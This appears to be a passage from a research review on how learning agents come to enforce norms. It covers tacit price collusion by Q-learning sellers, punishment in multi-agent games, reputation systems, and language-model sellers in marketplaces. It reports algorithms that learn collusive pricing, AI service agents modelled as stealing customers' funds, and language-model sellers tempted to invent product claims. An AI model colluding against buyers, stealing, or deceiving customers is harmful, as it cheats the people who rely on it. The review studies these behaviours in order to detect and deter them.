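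On average, the sellers' profits rose 85% of the way from the competitive benchmark to the joint maximum. This figure varied from 70% to 90% across learning settings. Nobody had told the sellers to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through prices.

In this market, the norm is to keep prices high, undercutting counts as the violation, and the rival's later price cut is a possible penalty. Buyers would be better off if the sellers broke this norm constantly. Economists often reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding one another for keeping prices up and punishing those who cut them.

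Two of the four tests would reveal little about these sellers, because each looks up its price in a table using its own and its rival's last prices. If the rival stopped retaliating but kept charging its usual price, a seller that had settled on a constant price would see the same two prices as before and charge the same price again. With learning off, it would do this forever. Making the retaliation milder would have no effect on prices either, since no seller triggers it. The third test doesn't apply, because every seller always sees its rival's last price.

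The remaining test is to force a violation. Once prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues took control of one seller for a single period and cut its price to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The rival cut its own price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

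The behaviour of the seller that had undercut is the most direct evidence of anticipation. When a pair had settled at 1.78 and the experimenters forced one seller down to 1.74, that seller cut its price by a further 11% on average, to about 1.55, once it could set its own price again. Its rival went to roughly the same price in the same period. Calvano and colleagues argue that the seller must have been anticipating the punishment, because the rival's last price was still high and gave it no other reason to cut.

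But the further cut could also be ordinary undercutting. Under this market's demand function, a seller maximizing only its current-period profit would charge about 1.61 if its rival charged 1.78. However, 1.55 is lower than that motive alone would suggest.

### Could the price war be left over from early training?

Lambin (2024) offers another explanation in *Less than meets the eye*. The sellers form their estimates of each price while both are experimenting, and keep them after the experiments stop. In Lambin's account, these lasting estimates produce both the high prices and the apparent punishment, so the punishment isn't what keeps prices high.

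The starting values in Calvano and colleagues' tables show how this could happen. They set each entry to what that price would earn against a rival choosing at random. Against such a rival the best price is about 1.58, so an untrained seller prefers 1.58 in every situation. Random exploration then updates each entry about 20 times, which leaves the starting value with only about 3% of the weight. But many of these updates happen while the rival is still choosing largely at random, so they produce much the same estimates. A seller pushed away from its usual prices could therefore drop to around 1.58, whatever the cause of the disturbance. After one seller was forced to cut its price from 1.78, the rival's price fell to about 1.54. Old estimates could explain most of that drop, though perhaps not all.

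Two results from Calvano and colleagues favour real retaliation. When they trained sellers that could not retaliate because they had no memory of past prices, profits ended only slightly above what the coarse list of prices would produce by itself. When they reduced the discount factor to 0.35, so that later losses hardly counted, the profit gain fell to 16%. Lambin reports that memoryless sellers in this market also charge more than the competitive price, so the disagreement may partly be about how much more. Both controls involve training new sellers, so they suggest that memory and future profit matter during learning but don't show what a trained seller predicts when it sets a price.

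A later study, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), makes anticipation part of the definition of collusion. Collusion is "genuine" if sellers keep prices high because they anticipate retaliation, and "spurious" if they are just missing a chance to earn more. The researchers deliberately produced spurious collusion with sellers that had no memory and so could not punish one another. The sellers offered identical products, which cost 1 to make, to buyers willing to pay up to 2. Sellers that explored at random almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Other sellers started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn, and tried a new price only when the last one had earned less than expected. They settled on much higher prices.

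### Retaliation against a price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price rises set off price wars, just as price cuts do. A rival has no reason to punish a price rise, because it gains customers from it. They also found that the algorithms may settle on outcomes worse for the sellers than ordinary competition, and penalise moves away from those outcomes. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium can include such behaviour, but question whether it works like collusion between people.

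In their 2023 study, Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion. They point to the "grim trigger", a textbook strategy in which sellers abandon the high price forever after anyone departs from it, even by charging more. They find it puzzling, though, that programs would learn by trial and error to punish price rises. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical study, derives a rule of this type for Q-learning sellers. Each seller charges the high price only if everybody charged it in the previous period, and otherwise charges the competitive price. In another version, prices then climb back step by step, as they did in the simulations.

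The reply holds for deterrence, since a seller that undercuts still loses money whether or not its rival would have reacted the same way to a price rise. But a rival that starts a price war even after a price rise that benefits it doesn't seem to be recognising violations. It may be responding to unfamiliar prices in a way that happens to penalise undercutting. Den Boer and colleagues also show that, in a simplified market with two prices, strategies that are not collusive can produce the same pattern of cut and recovery.

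Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, studied sellers in a market where either weak demand or undercutting can cause a low price. These sellers also learned price wars that eventually faded, and both causes set them off. This experiment comes closest to varying what a punisher can see, but the uncertainty was there throughout training, so it doesn't show whether a seller would exploit a rival that suddenly couldn't see what it was doing.

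### What the sellers fail to predict

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and tested them with learning turned off. The original pattern reappeared. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 946 (92% of all pairs). On average, the seller that made the cut gained 0.035 in that period and then lost 0.208 in discounted profit. A forced price rise had much the same effect as a cut. The rival lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.51 in 960 pairs.

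The recovery of prices was weak evidence of a punishment scheme. With learning off, the last two prices determine the next two, so each pair of sellers must end up at a fixed pair of prices or in a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, there was only one such end point, and the sellers reached it from all 225 starting situations. These pairs would therefore return to their usual prices after any disturbance. Even sellers with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained sellers. The trained sellers did return faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14.

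The standard test is also limited as evidence of deterrence, because the seller forced to cut its price then returns to its old policy. If that policy responds badly to the new prices, the seller causes part of its own loss. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes an extreme case in which sellers sustain high prices through "self-punishment" that doesn't depend on the rival's actions.

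Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore worked out each seller's best plan against its partner's fixed policy, including what to do after the first price cut. This plan earned 17.5% more on average than the seller's own policy, and only 124 of the 2,048 sellers had nothing to gain from it. An agent that could forecast its partner's reactions and plan around them would have found the better plan. These sellers kept their prices high partly because they had stopped experimenting and never tried that plan.

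Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, had found that in about half of their sessions each seller was playing a best response along its usual path, and that the average shortfall was only 0.2%. They concluded that even a clever opponent could hardly exploit the sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the results differ because the earlier measure covers only a single price change from the usual position, followed by a return to the old policy. A plan with several price changes can be profitable even if the first change alone is not. The amount of training also explains some of the gap. In five pairs that trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%.

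Two further tests used new opponents. One was a scripted seller that cooperates until another seller undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Of the trained sellers, 77% undercut it within four periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as a sign that the sellers have no working model of their opponent. The test seems too hard to support that conclusion, because a seller sees only the last two prices, which don't reveal that this opponent will never return to cooperating. The test may also have started at a price where the seller had not learned to cooperate.

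The other test paired sellers from separate training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises joint profit, prices fell from 0.67 with the original partner to 0.13 with a stranger. They fell just as far when both sellers had previously settled on the same price. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test but let the sellers keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A seller's estimates seem to apply only to the partner it trained with. If it had learned that undercutting brings retaliation in general, you would expect more of its restraint to survive a change of partner.

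### Sellers with neural networks

The sellers may have learned little about rarely visited situations only because they used tables, which treat each pair of prices as a separate case. A neural network can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained sellers with soft actor-critic, which uses one network to set prices and another to estimate their value. After 50,000 periods, the average profit gain was about 30%, far below the Q-learning sellers' 85%.

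Frick forced each seller to undercut once, and the cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. When it was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. The share of unprofitable cuts had been slightly higher, 41%, after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. At that level, a seller has almost nothing to gain by changing its price, even if nobody retaliates, so the share of unprofitable cuts can't measure deterrence unless prices are also high.

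Among the sellers that could not profit from undercutting, Frick consistently found one period of punishment followed by a gradual return. In one run that Frick examined closely, prices climbed back to their high level after a small cut but settled near the competitive level after a large one. This looks more like a graded penalty than the behaviour of most Q-learning pairs, which return to the same prices wherever they start, but value estimates alone could still produce it. With another common training method, proximal policy optimisation, Frick's sellers reached a profit gain above 80% within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally, so they held back from undercutting without any threat of punishment.

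A simple rule can also produce retaliation. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learning sellers learned "win-stay, lose-shift": repeat an action that went well and change one that did not. A seller following this rule would respond to a rival's price cut because its own profit had dropped, without representing what the rival did.

### Which tests have researchers run?

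Researchers have run the forced-violation test on sellers that learn with tables and on sellers that learn with neural networks. The results fit learned value estimates, which can make an agent act as though it expected a penalty in situations it met often enough in training. The results don't require an explicit forecast, and the Q-learning sellers' failure to find some profitable plans is evidence against one. The empty room in the berry experiment was a version of the first test. None of these pricing studies gave a trained seller a visible sign that the penalty had changed, or a rival that had stopped watching. Those experiments would best distinguish a forecast from a value estimate.

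An agent might also use penalties to steer what its partner learns. This requires a different prediction, of how a penalty will change the partner's policy. The Q-learning sellers don't make this prediction, since they treat the rival's price as part of the situation. Their retaliation may still teach the rival something during training, but they also retaliate when the rival's learning is off. The adaptive punishers of Tang and colleagues come closer, because they punish less when punishment has no effect, though they do so by following a formula the designers supplied. To test for steering, an experimenter could let an agent face one partner that learns and another that visibly doesn't. An agent that penalises only to teach should not penalise the second.

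## Why would a learning agent punish others, and which norms result?

In the poisonous-berry world, agents had a reason to punish because a correct hit earned them 15 points. Without such a reward, punishing usually takes the punisher time or effort and may provoke retaliation, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that follows.

### Who bears the cost?

In the five-player game from earlier, each agent can put 1 point into a pot that is tripled and split equally. If everyone contributes, each agent gains 2 points. If one agent keeps its point, it gains 2.4 and the other four gain 1.4 each.

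Any of the four can fine the agent that held back. The fine takes 1.5 points from the target and costs the punisher 1 point. Models of peer punishment, such as *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), usually assume that the fine is larger than the punisher's cost. Suppose that one fine makes the agent contribute in the next round. Each of the four then gains 0.6, or 2.4 in total, for a cost of 1. But for any one of them, the choice looks like this:

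| | You do nothing | You punish |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else punishes | 0 | −0.4 |
| Somebody else punishes | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Doing nothing is better in both rows, although all four agents would gain 0.35 each if they split the cost. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. A second-order free-rider contributes to the pot, unlike an ordinary free-rider, but leaves the punishing to others. If the fine worked for two rounds, a lone punisher would gain 0.2 and the other three would gain 1.2 each, so every agent would still prefer somebody else to punish.

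One proposed solution is to punish agents that fail to punish. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) points out that this can go on forever, because somebody must then punish those who don't punish the non-punishers. Groups can also reward punishers or leave punishment to a central authority. Language-model agents seem to favour an authority. In the 30 runs of *Internal vs. External* (2026) in which such agents discussed rules for their own group, they proposed many penalties, but never one that an agent would pay to impose on another.

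*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) shows why extra levels of punishment don't help. In its model, farms must trade with each other to produce beer, and a farm that gives some of its beer to humans expands more slowly than one that keeps it all. Some farms refuse to trade with farms that give nothing, others also refuse to trade with farms that lack this first rule, and so on. Nobody checks for the highest rule, so a farm can drop it without being punished and may gain trading partners. Once farms drop that rule, nobody enforces the one below it, so the rules disappear one by one from the top down.

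A rule that refers to itself avoids this. If farms trade only with farms that hold exactly the same rule, any farm that weakens the rule loses its partners. Chassang proves that a population with such a rule can resist rare invaders.

Chassang also simulated 100 farms for 100 rounds, with a language model making each farm's decisions from a short list of written principles. Humans received 14% of the beer when the farms started without enforcement, 22% when they started by refusing to trade with farms that didn't commit to giving, and 27% when they also had the self-referring rule. But the refusals reduced successful trades from 99% to 92% under the simpler rule and to 76% when the self-referring rule was added, so adding it brought humans hardly any more beer in total. By the last 20 rounds, humans' share had fallen to about 6% in all three groups.

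In this model, excluded farms expand less, so their principles become rarer even though no farm learns to fear exclusion. Removing violators lowers violations in a similar way. Enforcing the self-referring rule hurts a minority badly because it leaves them few farms to trade with. Chassang found that giving to humans lasted longer if farms gave and enforced only when enforcers were a large majority.

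### A bonus for punishing what the group punishes

Köster and colleagues decided in advance which berries were taboo. Vinitsky and colleagues wanted groups to develop their own norms, so they rewarded agents for punishing without specifying a forbidden act. In their Classifier Norm Model, each agent learns to predict which situations lead to punishment and receives a bonus for punishing in those situations.

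Each agent has a separate network for this, called a classifier. It learns from the public record of all opportunities to punish. Its input $c$ is the image that the potential punisher saw just before deciding, and its output $\Psi(c)$ is a probability of punishment. Let $z$ be 1 if the agent fired its beam and 0 if it didn't. For $M$ opportunities, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)}\big[\,z\log \Psi(c) + (1-z)\log(1-\Psi(c))\,\big].$$

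The loss is low when the classifier gives high probabilities to opportunities where somebody fires and low probabilities to the rest. Confident mistakes raise it most. If nobody fires, a prediction of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, while a prediction of 0.6 adds 0.9.

The researchers train the classifier on samples of 32 hits and 1,024 opportunities without a hit, and give both groups the same total weight. An output above 0.5 therefore means that agents fire more often in such situations than they do on average, not that an agent would probably fire. If agents fire at 2% of all opportunities but at 3% of those involving a grey agent, an accurate classifier outputs about 0.6 for grey agents. So even a slight tendency to hit one kind of agent counts as group disapproval.

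The bonus depends on this output:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent fires and } \Psi \ge 0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if the agent fires and } \Psi < 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if the agent does not fire.}\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ is twice $\alpha$, so the penalty for punishing against the group's pattern is larger than the reward for punishing in line with it. The agent also sees whether the classifier's output is above 0.5 before it decides, so it can get the bonus by firing at agents the group already tends to hit. This updates the record and strengthens the classifiers' predictions, which makes those agents even more likely to be targeted. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect.

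The bonus removes the second-order free-rider problem by design, because an agent that leaves punishing to others misses out on it. Vinitsky and colleagues base it on the assumption that people are motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of. Agents get no such bonus for complying. The classifier evaluates what a punisher sees when looking at another agent, so an agent can't use it to judge its own conduct and still has to learn from being punished.

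### What the groups learned

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games in which agents must both work and agree on what work to do. In one, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents can replant 384 berry sites in red, green or blue. Eating a berry earns 1 point, or 2 if it is the agent's favourite colour, which is red for half the agents and green for the rest. Each site produces berries at a rate proportional to the number of sites with the same colour. If agents ate every berry as soon as it appeared, the sites would together produce about 0.12 berries per step with an even mix of colours and about 0.37 with a single colour.

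In the other game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents eat apples worth 1 point each. The apples grow near water with two kinds of pollution, and they grow faster the more one kind outnumbers the other. If agents clean up both kinds equally, the apples don't grow any faster.

In both games, agents can freeze or remove one another with the beam described earlier. As before, an agent's colour shows its latest work, and grey means it has only been eating. In an early version of the berry game, once nearly every site had the same colour, cooperative agents had little left to replant and could be mistaken for free-riders. The agents learned to keep recolouring berries just to avoid turning grey. The researchers then made agents less likely to turn grey as one colour took over.

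They ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared the results with agents that had neither the classifier nor the bonus. In the berry game, the most common colour came to occupy more than half the sites on average. In the cleaning game, groups chose one kind of pollution to clean. Groups earned more than the comparison agents in both games, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment and leaving out the bonuses.

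The total number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain didn't come from less punishment. Agents without the bonus also hit one another, often to get at food, but agents learn little from these hits if they fall on everyone alike. Suppose an agent has 500 opportunities to hit grey agents and 500 to hit working agents, and hits 100 times. If the hits are evenly spread, each kind of agent has a 10% chance of being hit per opportunity, so starting to work doesn't help an agent avoid punishment. If 90 of the 100 hits fall on grey agents, the chance is 18% for grey agents and 2% for working agents, and $p-q$, the extra risk that comes with a violation, rises from 0 to 16 percentage points.

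Vinitsky and colleagues checked for this kind of change in the berry game. They estimated how likely an agent was to be hit when it was grey, when it had the most common colour, and when it had the second most common. With the bonus, agents were punished more for departing from the group's pattern, which gave them a reason both to work and to plant the same colour as the others.

### Public and private sanctions

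The researchers then changed parts of the cleaning game's design, running each change ten times. When each classifier learned only from hits its own agent had observed, groups earned more than without the model but less than with public sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that private observation supplies too few examples, so the classifier learns a noisier version of the norm. Private records also differ between agents, which could lead agents to punish different things. Giving every agent the same small sample of public sanctions would help separate these explanations.

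Another test set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.9 instead of 1 and 2. An agent could then gain by firing against the group's pattern if that got it an extra apple, since the apple was worth 1 point and the deduction was only 0.9. Returns fell slightly but stayed above those of agents without the model. None of these tests kept the classifier's prediction while removing the bonus, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the motive to punish and how much from knowing what others punish.

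Groups whose classifiers kept learning soon lost their early gains, perhaps because they forgot what they had suppressed. In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. They chose these cutoffs using trial runs that showed when balanced accuracy passed 90%. Most of the change in planting also happened within the first 100 million steps. Freezing the classifiers prevents forgetting, but it also prevents a group from updating what it counts as a violation if circumstances change.

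### How a group can settle on a norm nobody prefers

Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, although every agent preferred either red or green. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and agents that replant in another colour risk being punished.

The game's payoffs help explain why this is hard to undo. If the field had an even mix of colours and agents ate all colours equally, the group could earn at most about 0.16 points per step. It could earn 0.37 from an all-blue field and 0.55 from an all-red or all-green one, before subtracting losses from punishment. Agreeing on blue is therefore more than twice as good as not agreeing, but a third worse than agreeing on red or green. A single agent that plants red slows the growth of blue berries and risks punishment, while the group benefits from red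 only if many others switch too.

The Classifier Norm Model favours whatever pattern the group already punishes slightly more than average, which may have little to do with the common good. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the early pattern could be as simple as hitting agents that compete for a visible berry. They accept that in some games the method might select only harmful or very unfair norms. The method also works from a single image, so it can only produce norms about behaviour that leaves a visible trace.

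A bonus for punishing can also keep agents from learning the original task. Tang and colleagues tested a related method from Yaman and colleagues, which rewards agents for punishing in line with a group consensus. In the two-agent coin game, both agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins.

### Punishment by partners and by bystanders

In the two games of Vinitsky and colleagues, any agent can punish any other within range. Dasgupta and Musolesi instead distinguish direct punishment, in which an agent punishes its own partner, from third-party punishment, in which an agent outside an interaction punishes one of the participants. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect.

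Five agents play for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. At the start of an episode, each agent either chooses a partner using the others' public reputation scores or gets one at random. After each round, agents can punish their partners, agents from other pairs, or both, depending on the experiment. Cooperating adds 1 to an agent's reputation and defecting subtracts 1. Punishing a defector adds 2, while punishing a cooperator subtracts 3. Separate networks choose partners, play the game and decide whether to punish. Each experiment ran 20 times.

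They used two versions of the payoffs for punishing a defector:

| Target and version | Punisher | Target | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector, costly version | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Defector, profitable version | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Cooperator, both versions | −10 | −3 | −13 |

When punishing reduced the punisher's own reward, agents didn't learn to punish, and every population ended in defection. This happened even when punishing a defector improved an agent's reputation and agents could choose partners by reputation. In theory, this combination could solve the second-order free-rider problem, because agents that punished defectors would attract better partners. The design may have made that benefit hard to learn. An agent can attract a better partner only in a later episode, and with the discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for 35% of its value. A good reputation also brings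 little benefit while nearly everyone defects.

In the profitable version, all populations learned to cooperate. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But populations with only direct punishment earned the most in total, especially when agents could choose their partners, and populations with both kinds earned the least.

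These differences come partly from mistakes. Agents that punished their own partners often hit cooperators at first. They began to punish defectors more reliably after about episode 140, and cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. By then they had learned to spare cooperators, so punishment became rare, though about one agent in ten still defected. Third-party punishers targeted defectors better early on, and cooperation spread sooner, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that this happened because defectors became scarce before every agent had learned to tell them from cooperators. Punishing one cooperator reduces the group's total reward by 13 points, as much as punishing 13 defectors, which helps explain why more cooperation didn't bring more total reward.

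When punishment is profitable, punishers earn points only from defectors, so the incentive to punish shrinks as defection does. With direct punishment and random partners, the researchers saw small cycles in which cooperation rose, free-riding returned and punishment increased again. These cycles didn't appear when agents could choose their partners. At the end of training, agents in every population with partner selection chose cooperators almost every time.

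Showing reputations to the network that decides on punishment led to worse results, and defection became common. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that punishment works better when it depends on what an agent has just done rather than on its past. If agents with a bad record are likely to be punished even when they cooperate, cooperating does little to lower that risk.

The overall pattern held in populations of 5 to 30 agents. But the designers again decided what counted as a violation. They also tested only a loss of 3 and a gain of 2 for punishing a defector, so the results don't show how small a reward would have been enough.

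### Can punishment emerge without a bonus?

Agents can fail to learn effective punishment even without an incentive to leave it to others. Tang and colleagues also tested agents with a separate punishing network that learns from the whole group's reward, which removes the incentive to protect its own agent's reward by not punishing. The network still failed to learn effective punishment in the coin game. At the start of training, other agents don't yet respond to punishment, so punishing brings no benefit. If the network then stops punishing, the others can't learn to respond.

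In a two-player game, an agent can often punish the other by withholding cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 2 and the other loses 1. Whatever the other player does, defecting scores 1 point more in the current round than cooperating, so an agent that retaliates by defecting benefits immediately.

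Suppose you cooperate 70% of the time after your partner has cooperated, and never after it has defected. If your partner defects, it gains 1 point now but loses an expected 1.4 points in the next round, because your cooperation is worth 2 points to it. If its discount factor is above about 0.71, it does best by always cooperating. It then earns an average of 0.4 points per round, while you earn 1.3. Researchers call a policy like this extortion, because the partner's best choice is to accept an unequal split.

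Meulemans and colleagues found that agents can learn extortion without any bonus for punishing. Their "learning-aware" agents train over many consecutive episodes with the same partner, which updates its own policy between episodes, so later rewards reflect what the agent has taught its partner. This lets agents learn to steer their partners, which the Q-learning price-setters couldn't do. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, both became cooperative. But groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because without ordinary learners responding to retaliation, they couldn't learn that it works.

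*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes a similar process in which the partner's weights don't change during play. Agents train against a varied pool of opponents and learn to work out, within an episode, how best to respond to their current opponent. This makes them vulnerable to extortion, since a partner can influence their behaviour by changing its own. When two agents with extortion policies train together, they push each other towards cooperation.

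Partner selection can also favour retaliation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), mutual cooperation rose steadily only after most agents with a cooperative record had learned to retaliate against defectors. When agents could identify their opponents, they could learn a different response to each one, and mutual cooperation didn't become common even with partner selection. A defector only had to learn to exploit the partner it chose, while a cooperator had to learn to retaliate against every defector.

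Retaliation doesn't develop in every population. When Dasgupta and Musolesi removed both punishment and partner selection, their agents could still withhold cooperation from partners that had defected or had a bad reputation, but they all ended up defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested a two-player cleaning game in which agents could freeze each other with a beam. As learning-aware agents became more cooperative, they used the beam less. It may have become an effective threat, or the agents may no longer have needed it. One test would be to train new pairs without the beam and see whether they still learned to share the cleaning.

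Withholding cooperation works less well as a punishment in larger groups. In the five-agent example, an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider saves 0.4 points, but each of the others loses 0.6, including those who contributed. Because compliant agents and violators receive the same penalty, it gives them no reason to comply. Punishing only the violator requires something like a fine or a beam, and if using it leaves the punisher with fewer points than withholding a contribution would, the second-order free-rider problem returns.

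## Does a bad reputation work as a penalty?

If agents punish a free-rider by withholding contributions from the whole group, compliant agents suffer too. A reputation lets them withhold cooperation from the violator alone. Punishing this way also requires little sacrifice, since refusing to deal with a known cheat is often in an agent's own interest. But a lower score doesn't hurt the violator until other agents read it and choose to deal with someone else.

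### How a lower score becomes a loss

Suppose a violation gains 5 points, and a bad name then costs the violator 0.2 points per step because fewer agents will trade with it. If the record lasts $K$ steps, the discounted loss is

$$0.2\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{K-1}) = 0.2\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss outweighs the gain if the record lasts at least 29 steps, and a permanent record means a loss of 20 points. So a mild reaction from others can deter a violation if it goes on long enough. But this kind of penalty is hard to learn from, because each loss is a trade that didn't happen. The poison in the berry world was similar, in that it only made later berries worth less.

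An agent that can start again under a new name may escape most of this penalty. If taking a new name loses an agent 1 point, and newcomers earn 0.2 points less per step for their first ten steps, restarting loses it about 2.9 points. The agent therefore still gains from the violation, however long the old record lasts. Distrusting newcomers for longer would increase the loss from restarting, but honest newcomers would also lose more points.

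*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice for AI agents that sell services. An agent attracts more business when it has better ratings and a longer record to support them. In each period, it can either serve its customers for a fee or steal part of the money they have entrusted to it and continue with a damaged or new reputation. Suppose customers entrust it with 1,000 units per period, its fee is 5%, and it could steal half. Stealing would bring in 500 units instead of 50, and the extra 450 equals nine periods of fees. Ignoring discounting and the price of a new name, stealing would pay if the agent could regain its full business under that name in fewer than nine periods.

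A good reputation therefore gives an agent more to lose by cheating, but it also lets the agent steal more. Gatta and colleagues propose that an agent put down a deposit proportional to its business and forfeit it if it cheats. In the example, a deposit of 45% of the entrusted money would cancel the extra gain. The deposit also ties up capital, which makes honest work less profitable. Reputation may also be a weak penalty under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for recording AI agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain. The standard doesn't tie an identity to a verified person or company, so an agent's owner may be able to abandon a bad record with little loss.

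### Reinforcement learners with reputations

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a visible record makes agents contribute more. The researchers used Clean Up, a simpler form of the earlier cleaning game, with five agents and one kind of pollution. The apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river. The researchers trained 120 agents for each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, agents received information on how much every group member had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, they received it only for agents within nine squares.

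Identifiable groups earned 604 points per episode on average, compared with 339 for anonymous groups. The identifiable groups also cleaned for 422 steps, compared with 299. Human groups playing a version with different settings showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 1,227 points when players could identify one another and 982 when they couldn't.

The artificial agents cared about their reputation because the researchers made them. Each agent's reward included an extra term,

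$$r_i = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},\,0) - \beta\max(c_{\text{self}}-\bar c,\,0),$$

where $c_{\text{self}}$ is its own recent cleaning and $\bar c$ is the group average as far as the agent can tell. With $\alpha$ at about 2.7, an agent one cleaning step behind the average lost 2.7 points at every time step until it caught up or the record faded. Being ahead cost it far less, since $\beta$ was about 0.18. An agent with a poor record lost this reward even if the others treated it exactly as before. The experiment therefore shows that learners respond to a designer's penalty tied to a record, but not that they learn to value a good name for what it brings.

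Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, left it to the agents to penalise one another. Ten Q-learning agents met in random pairs, and each could cooperate by giving up 1 point so that its partner gained $b$ points. Every agent carried a public label, 0 or 1. Under the main rule, an agent received label 1 if it cooperated with a partner labelled 1 or defected against a partner labelled 0, and label 0 otherwise. In theory, a population that cooperates only with agents labelled 1 is stable under this rule. Models in which agents copy their more successful neighbours predict about 70% cooperation at $b = 5$.

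The Q-learners mostly defected. At $b = 5$, they cooperated barely more than under a useless rule that labelled everyone 0. Even at $b = 10$, cooperation reached only about 40%. Universal defection is also stable, because agents have no reason to earn a good label when nobody rewards it. The agents also weren't told that 1 meant "good", so they could equally have learned to cooperate with agents labelled 0.

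Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some learners with fixed agents that cooperated only with partners labelled 1. At $b = 5$, cooperation became reliable once these agents made up 20% of the population. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point now, and the resulting label brings it 5 points at the next meeting if that partner rewards the label, so the agent gains overall only if more than one partner in five does.

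Rewarding each agent partly for what its strategy would earn against itself raised cooperation, but to no more than 75%, because agents sometimes disagreed about which label to reward. Combining this reward with only 5% fixed agents produced at least 90% cooperation.

Cooperation was harder when agents also had to learn how to assign the labels. A randomly chosen agent judged each encounter and earned nothing for judging well. Without help, the agents learned to defect, which made the labels meaningless. Even when half the population was fixed agents, the learners cooperated with one another only 30% of the time. Adding the self-play reward raised this to 80%. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents could choose partners by reputation, but they also ended up defecting when agents lost points for punishing others.

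### Gossip among reinforcement learners

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studied agents that form opinions of those they observe and average them with the opinions of others nearby. Fifteen agents played a prisoner's dilemma in random groups of five. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while agents without reputations learned to defect. But Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, directly to its reward at every step. Defecting gained an agent 1 point per round, while going from the best possible reputation to the worst lowered its reward by 2 points per round. The agents could therefore learn to cooperate from this term alone, however others responded to their reputations.

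In Wu and Silva's second game, Harvest, ten agents pick apples, which stop growing back in an area once it is empty. Agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each on average, compared with about 50 for agents without reputations. Most of this gain appeared even when agents did not share their opinions, so gossip can explain only a small part of it.

Gossip changed who was punished. When every agent shared its opinions with all the others, agents more often aimed their beam, which temporarily removes its target, at those with bad reputations. Incomes also became less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation was removed so often that it may have had little chance to recover. If so, it also had little to gain by behaving better. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the benefits without making incomes less equal.

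### A score built from complaints

Wu and Silva's agents judge acts they can see, but an online marketplace often can't check whether a seller's claims are true. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty for this case in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. Their sellers are language models that write product listings and can add claims to attract buyers. These sellers have an incentive to lie. When language-model buyers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, even the least credulous model preferred the version with the invented feature 80% of the time.

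Let $f$ be the share of a seller's added claims that are false. The marketplace never observes $f$, only complaints. Some misled buyers complain, and a few satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Ignoring random noise, and assuming that the listing reaches all buyers, the complaint rate is

$$D = p_{\text{det}}\,f + p_{\text{false}}\,(1-f),$$

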